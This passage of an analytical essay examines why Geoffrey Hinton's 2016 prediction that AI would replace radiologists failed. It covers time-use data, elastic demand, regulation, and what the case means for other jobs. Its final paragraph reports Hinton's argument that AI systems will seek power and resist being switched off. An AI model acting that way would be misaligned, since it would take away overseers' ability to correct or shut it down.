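Other estimates are higher. Langlotz averaged the Vancouver results with a study of one trainee specialising in brain and spine imaging, and found that performing and interpreting scans took 66.7 per cent of the time. *Guidelines and recommendations for radiologist staffing, education and training*, a European document, cites a Japanese planning assumption of about 60 per cent. Mousa's 36 per cent is probably too low for a typical radiologist, although nobody seems to have measured a large, varied sample.

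Her claim that radiologists spend most of their time on other activities "like talking to patients and fellow clinicians" is also misleading. In Langlotz's average, talking to patients took 0.2 per cent of their time, and all conversations with patients, doctors, nurses and technologists together took about 11 per cent. Some of the other work could also be automated. Choosing the settings for each scan took 5.5 per cent of their time, and Langlotz cites research in which software could do this for 69 per cent of scans with 95 per cent accuracy.

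### What happened when hospitals gave up film

Even if reading scans is most of the job, whether faster reading means fewer radiologists depends on how many more scans doctors order. Economists call demand elastic when it rises strongly as a service becomes cheaper. If demand rises enough, making a service more efficient increases the total resources used to provide it. This is the Jevons paradox, named after William Stanley Jevons, a Victorian economist who argued that more efficient steam engines would make Britain burn more coal. In the same way, software that speeds up reading could increase the total time radiologists spend on scans.

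Mousa gives the example of the move from film to digital images in the early 2000s. At Vancouver General Hospital, radiologists' productivity rose by 27 per cent for plain X-rays and 98 per cent for CT within a year. No radiologists lost their jobs. In the US, the number of scans per 1,000 insured patients rose by 60 per cent between 2000 and 2008. Patients' visits to doctors didn't rise as much, so doctors must have been ordering more scans per visit.

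The change mainly reduced the wait for results. The typical X-ray report for a patient sent home from an emergency department took 76 hours before the change and 38 afterwards. For patients admitted to hospital, the wait fell from 84 hours to 35. A doctor who has to decide on treatment today has little use for a report that arrives in three days, so quicker results made scans worth ordering in more cases. Whole-body CT, once reserved for exceptional injuries, became a common choice.

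The example is weak because imaging was already growing. A radiologist who otherwise praised the essay commented at Works in Progress that the rise of CT and MRI was well under way before hospitals went digital. Workload figures support this. The average US radiologist handled about 11,100 procedures in 1992, 12,800 in 1998–99 and 13,900 in 2003, according to AuntMinnie's *Rad workload shows double-digit increase*. More than half of that increase came before 2000.

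Some of the 60 per cent rise in scans would have happened even if hospitals had kept using film. Issue Number One's *AI promised productivity gains for radiologists* (2026) points to an ageing population, since older people have at least twice as many scans as everyone else. It also describes emergency and primary care doctors who order scans to protect themselves from lawsuits.

The reason demand for scans is growing matters for predicting AI's effect on radiologists. If faster reading leads doctors to order more scans, better AI will increase the number of scans further, and radiologists will stay busy. If demand is growing mainly because people are getting older and doctors fear lawsuits, it will grow at much the same rate with or without better AI. A large enough gain in efficiency could then outpace demand and reduce the need for radiologists.

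### How many more scans would it take?

The effect of faster reading on the number of radiologists needed depends on how much of their time they spend reading. Suppose that 100 scans take radiologists 100 hours, 36 for reading and 64 for everything else, and that the other work grows in proportion to the number of scans. If AI halves the reading time, 100 scans take 82 hours. Hospitals would then need 122 scans to fill 100 hours, a rise of 22 per cent. The table gives the rise needed to keep the number of radiologists level in four cases.

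| Reading as a share of the work | AI halves reading time | AI does all the reading |
|---|---|---|
| 36% | 22% | 56% |
| 70% | 54% | 233% |

A rise in scans like the one between 2000 and 2008 would be enough to keep the number of radiologists from falling in three of the four cases. But if reading is 70 per cent of the job and AI does all of it, the number of scans would have to more than triple.

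Assuming that radiologists' other work grows with the number of scans overstates the demand for radiologists. Supervising scans and discussing results increase with the number of scans, but teaching and meetings mostly don't. If none of the other work grew and AI halved the time needed to read each scan, hospitals would need twice as many scans to keep radiologists equally busy, whatever share of the job reading takes.

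Langlotz estimates how 15 uses of AI would affect each of a radiologist's tasks, relying on his own judgement where he found no published evidence. Over five years, he expects AI to cut the hours radiologists need to work by 33 per cent, with a range of 14 to 49 per cent. Most of the projected reduction comes from software that drafts reports and from leaving some normal scans to AI alone.

Langlotz predicts that growth in imaging will more than make up for this, so radiologists are unlikely to lose their jobs. But scans would have to rise by 49 per cent in five years to offset his central estimate of a 33 per cent cut. He says that CT, MRI and similar scans nearly doubled over the past decade, which is only about 41 per cent every five years. At the low end of his range, a rise of 16 per cent would be enough, and he thinks the real effect will probably fall below his central estimate because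 few hospitals will adopt every tool.

The central estimate also assumes that AI will handle half of all mammograms and 40 per cent of X-rays without a radiologist, as Katz wants. American hospitals can't do that until the rules change.

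## How has Hinton explained the error, and does the case apply to other jobs?

Hinton has revisited the forecast at least four times since 2023. He has admitted more mistakes over time, but he still expects AI to eventually read nearly all scans.

### Hinton's account from 2023 to 2026

In 2023, with three years of his ten-year limit left, Hinton predicted that deep learning would match radiologists in another 10 or 15 years, between 2033 and 2038, according to the resident in The New Republic. The resident's October 2024 article seems to be the only source for this revision. It doesn't quote Hinton or give the occasion, so it is hard to tell whether he meant matching radiologists' accuracy on tests or their work in hospitals.

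In May 2025, Hinton told The New York Times that he had spoken too broadly in 2016 and hadn't made clear that he meant only image analysis. AuntMinnie's *Hinton acknowledges mistake in predicting AI replacement of radiologists* reports that he thought he was wrong about the timing but not the direction. He now expected "a combination of A.I. and a radiologist" to do most of the reading. Radiologists had been saying this for years. A comment in the 2023 thread *Does anyone know of any AI-related predictions by Hinton?* quotes An Tang, who chaired an AI task force for the Canadian Association of Radiologists. Tang expected a doctor with an algorithm to beat either one alone, because they make different kinds of mistakes.

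Two months later the journalist Nicholas Thompson asked Hinton whether he had been wrong only about the timeframe. Hinton replied that he had expected AI to interpret most medical images within about five years, "with radiologists just checking up on them". He said he never meant that there would be no jobs for radiologists who advise patients on treatment. In the transcript, Digital Watch's *Are we creating alien beings?* (2025), he admits that he was wrong "by about a factor of three", partly because he "underestimated the conservativeness of the medical profession". Thompson calculated that this meant 2031. Hinton wouldn't commit to the date, saying it would be foolish to be exact after getting it so wrong once. Applying the same factor to his ten-year limit would give 2046.

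Hinton gave Big Technology a fuller explanation in June 2026. He said demand for health care is elastic, so when AI makes reading scans faster and cheaper, hospitals do more of them instead of employing fewer radiologists. He also admitted that he hadn't known enough about what radiologists do. His "model for radiologist" was one former student, who had a medical degree and had done a physics PhD with him. The student "didn't particularly like people" and took a job just interpreting scans.

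Hinton now calls the forecast "way early". He thinks doctors will eventually consult radiologists about scans only in "a few very tricky cases". When the interviewer asked whether there would be fewer radiologists than today, he said he didn't know for sure. He still seems to follow the field from a distance. He said about a hundred systems for interpreting scans had federal approval. Mousa had counted far more nine months earlier, though not all the models in her total interpret images.

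### Does the clarification fit the 2016 remark?

Hinton's statement that he was only talking about images doesn't fit his advice to stop training radiologists. A forecast about image reading would justify that advice only if reading images were the whole job. If AI had taken over the reading by 2021 but radiologists still supervised scans, advised patients and checked the software, hospitals would have needed new radiologists to replace those who retired.

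The story about the student suggests that this is what he believed. If he pictured radiologists as never talking to people, he can't have been setting aside that part of the job. The story therefore casts doubt on what he told Thompson, and it is more convincing because it explains why he gave the advice. It also makes him look worse, so he had little reason to invent it.

"Wrong on timing but not direction" is also generous, because the advice to stop training people "now" was about timing. A medical student choosing a specialty needs to know whether the work will last 5 years or 30. The resident in The New Republic complains that such predictions "can always be updated", and because Hinton won't name a new date, nobody can say when he would be wrong again. He does have a case on accuracy, since the models released in 2026 are much closer to outperforming radiologists than any that existed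 in 2016.

### Where Hinton and Mousa agree

Hinton now gives two of Mousa's reasons himself, that demand for scans grows and that a radiologist's job involves more than reading them. Mousa's evidence for the growth in demand is about waiting time, whereas Hinton says the radiologist's fee is a significant part of the cost of a scan, so faster reading makes scans cheaper.

Hinton's point about demand is hard to reconcile with his forecast. If AI reads nearly all scans alone, doubling the number of scans adds almost no reading for radiologists, whose jobs would then depend on the rest of their work. Mousa thinks they may end up busier even then.

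Like Mousa, Hinton uses talking to patients to illustrate the breadth of the job, saying that radiologists will still discuss treatments with people. This is a poor example because Langlotz's figures suggest that radiologists spend almost none of their time talking to patients. The former student was less unusual than Hinton now thinks, at least in how little he dealt with patients.

Hinton and Mousa agree only in part about the role of institutions. Hinton blames doctors' conservatism, which could fade as they get used to the software, while Mousa blames approval rules and insurance contracts. Those would stop even a hospital whose doctors were eager to use the software. The two explanations overlap, because radiologists have helped keep the approval rules in place.

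Mousa and Hinton disagree mainly about accuracy. Mousa stresses that models do worse in hospitals than in tests. Hinton told Big Technology that software will keep improving because it can draw on far more data than a doctor can, while "the radiologists aren't going to get better". But Mousa offers her explanation only for the first years of a technology's spread and accepts that it might not hold if AI's abilities rose sharply, so she could be right about the past decade even if Hinton is right about a later one.

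### When does software create more work for people?

Generalizing from radiology, Mousa expects software to lead to more human work at first in jobs where tasks are varied, stakes are high and demand is elastic. Elastic demand brings in more work, but people get a share of it only if the software can't do some of the tasks or if mistakes are serious enough that someone has to check the results. She thinks many of the more sophisticated knowledge jobs meet these conditions, but she doesn't name any.

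Mousa's contrasting example is content moderation, the removal of harmful or forbidden posts from social networks. Machines make 94 per cent of moderation decisions at Facebook and 98 per cent at Instagram, but she doesn't say how many moderators the platforms employ or whether the number has fallen. She argues that in radiology, software can do much of a task without shrinking the workforce, so she needs employment figures to support the contrast.

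Radiology is also a difficult precedent to apply because many radiologists weren't using AI. Mousa cites a 2024 estimate that 48 per cent of them used it at all. In a 2025 survey, only 19 per cent of respondents who had begun trying or using AI in radiology reported a high degree of success. These figures are good evidence that a profession can be slow to adopt software that does well in tests, but much weaker evidence of what happens to jobs once most people have adopted it.

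Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, left this out when he used the forecast on Joe Rogan's podcast to argue that AI won't wipe out jobs. He said "just about every radiologist is using AI in some way", according to OncoDaily's *Jensen Huang Delivers a Powerful, Hopeful Answer to Gloomy AI Job Forecasts*. Use has probably risen since 2024, but "just about every radiologist" is far more than 48 per cent.

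### Is radiology a fair test?

Gans also finds the case reassuring, although he thinks Hinton's prediction about reading scans, as distinct from his advice on training, was roughly right in direction. Gans compares radiologists to the canary in a coal mine. A live canary means the air is safe, even though a dead one doesn't prove there is gas, since canaries die for many reasons. He argues that because radiologists were an obvious target for AI and are thriving, other workers should feel more confident. He grants that the signal isn't perfect.

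Gans has a better record on this question than Hinton. In *Prediction Machines*, a book he co-wrote after the 2016 conference, he and his co-authors listed five roles that would remain for people in the short and medium term:

- choosing which image to take
- using live images during procedures
- interpreting the software's output
- training the software on new technologies
- overruling it, perhaps because of something it doesn't know

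They left open whether radiologists or other specialists would fill these roles. More recently, in his post about Mousa's essay, he wrote that AI was "far, far away" from diagnosing an image without being told what to look for, but about a year later RADAR was doing that with abdominal CT scans.

Radiologists' continued employment suggests that other jobs are safe from AI only if radiologists were at least as exposed to it as other workers. In *Radiology Automation Does Not Generalize to Other Jobs*, Ben West (2025) argues that radiologists have special protection because the law forbids replacing them with AI, medical providers can't bill for AI radiologists, and malpractice insurance doesn't cover AI radiologists.

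West checked ten radiology AI products that a chatbot had picked at random. Patients could not legally use any of them without a professional. Only one had its own billing code, and providers could use that code only alongside human work. Ten is a very small sample. Even if patients could use a quarter of all products on their own, a random ten would include none of those about one time in eighteen. But his conclusion doesn't depend on the sample, because no autonomous radiology tool seems to have US clearance.

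A rough calculation shows how much legal barriers weaken the canary argument. Suppose someone thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that AI will displace workers on a large scale. If radiologists had a 10 per cent chance of thriving in that case and a 90 per cent chance otherwise, their success should cut the estimate to 10 per cent. But if legal barriers gave them an 80 per cent chance of thriving even with large-scale displacement, the estimate should fall only to 47 per cent.

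West adds that headcount is a poor measure because the supply of radiologists is artificially limited. If demand fell, he would expect their pay to drop, but not necessarily their number. Their pay has risen, so Hinton's forecast fails on that measure too.

West is less convincing when he calls the forecast "an offhand remark/hope". Hinton hadn't studied the job, but he meant the forecast seriously. He called it "completely obvious" in public and repeated it the next year.

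West also thinks that Mousa understates the regulatory barriers. A commenter on Mousa's essay at Understanding AI agreed, and expected workers without such protection, such as software developers, to fare differently. Both are right that these barriers explain much of the forecast's failure, although Mousa overstated the one that retrained models face.

### Do the rules reflect tools that don't work?

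A commenter called titotal raised two objections to West's post. First, patients were never likely to buy readings from an AI company themselves, because they have to go to a hospital for the scan. The realistic threat is a hospital that has other staff take the scans and sends the images to an AI company. Second, some of this may be illegal because the tools don't yet work well enough, in which case the law is evidence that automation is harder than it looks.

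West replied that the user's licence status is what matters. The authorisation for one stroke product, for instance, limits it to neurovascular specialists and people with similar training, and a technician who used it to make a diagnosis would break the rules. He partly accepted the point about quality. He wrote that the products probably aren't more clearly safe and effective than eyeglasses, which Americans also can't get without an examination by a licensed optometrist. He called that "a very high bar".

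Who is right depends on the scan. Regulators had good reason to be cautious because the rebuilt CheXNet failed outside its own hospitals. But the American rules seem stricter than the evidence requires for normal mammograms, which Vara's software can already report on its own in Europe.

The reason for a rule affects what the case implies for other jobs. A rule that exists because models are unreliable should loosen as they improve, and the same unreliability would slow automation in jobs that need no licence. A rule that mainly protects a profession could remain even after models improve, but most workers have no such protection. NickLaing, another commenter on West's post, expects doctors to fight hard to keep their rules, because automation would in practice need the consent of the people it replaces.

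### Call centres, software and beginners

Hinton doesn't expect other workers to be as lucky as radiologists. He told Big Technology that demand for call centres is "not so elastic", because people ring to complain about a bill or look for a cheaper account. He said AI will know the right answers better than badly paid and poorly trained staff, and "will replace all of them". A year earlier, in the Digital Watch transcript, he had allowed that a few people might supervise the software. He compared the software to a mechanical digger that lets one man do the work of 20 with shovels.

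Hinton's interviewer at Big Technology told him that people who build AI for customer service say the software takes simple requests, such as password resets, and leaves staff to have longer and more valuable conversations with everyone else. They sell the software, but their argument has the same form as Mousa's about radiologists, and it can't be rebutted by elasticity alone. Staff would lose their jobs if the software handled every call, even if people rang twice as often, but if it handles only the easy ones, the number of jobs depends on how much time companies want to spend on the rest.

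In late 2025 Hinton made a similar forecast about programmers. Fortune (2025) reports that he expects AI, within a few years, to do software work that now takes a month of labour, after which projects will need "very few people". Six months later he gave elastic demand as the first reason he had been wrong about radiologists. Demand for software may be elastic too, because cheaper programming makes more projects worth starting. He may still be right, since programmers have no licence to protect them. But he again inferred how many people employers will need from what AI can do, and that inference failed in 2016.

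Even where a profession keeps growing, AI could make it harder to enter. Jones (2026), in *Geoffrey Hinton said to stop training radiologists*, suggests that AI may be absorbing the routine work that beginners used to learn from. As evidence, Jones cites a shortage of about 600 radiologic technologists, the people who operate the scanners, in the San Francisco Bay Area. A shortage of trained staff doesn't show that AI has taken beginners' work. Jones also runs workforce programmes at a hospital system that trains technologists.

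The resident in The New Republic has a better argument. Radiologists learn to read hard scans by first reading thousands of easy ones, and inexperienced radiologists are more likely to accept a wrong answer from AI. If software takes the easy scans, residents could finish their training less able to catch its mistakes.

### Hinton's warnings about AI risk

Critics also use the failed forecast against Hinton's warnings that AI could destroy humanity. In September 2026 Huang called Hinton's estimate of a 10 per cent chance of societal destruction irresponsible and brought up the radiologists, according to Dina (2026), in *'Don't ship the product'*. Bolt (2026), in *The 'Godfather of AI' Was Wrong About What AI Would Do*, uses the mistake to argue against heavy regulation. The mistake does show that Hinton can be very sure of himself on subjects he hasn't studied, which is a good reason to give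 little weight to his dates and percentages. He told Thompson the percentages were "gut feelings", and Scribner (2026), in *Enough predictions*, notes that he has also called such estimates a "wild guess". But he was wrong about a job and a market, and his warning rests on the argument that AI systems will seek power and try to avoid being switched off because both help them reach almost any goal. The number of radiologists has no bearing on whether that is true. Nor does one forecast that came too early show that he always expects too much of AI, since he told Fortune's readers in the same 2025 interview that it had progressed faster than he expected. Bolt argues that even experts can't predict what AI will do, but that is no reason to assume it will be safe.
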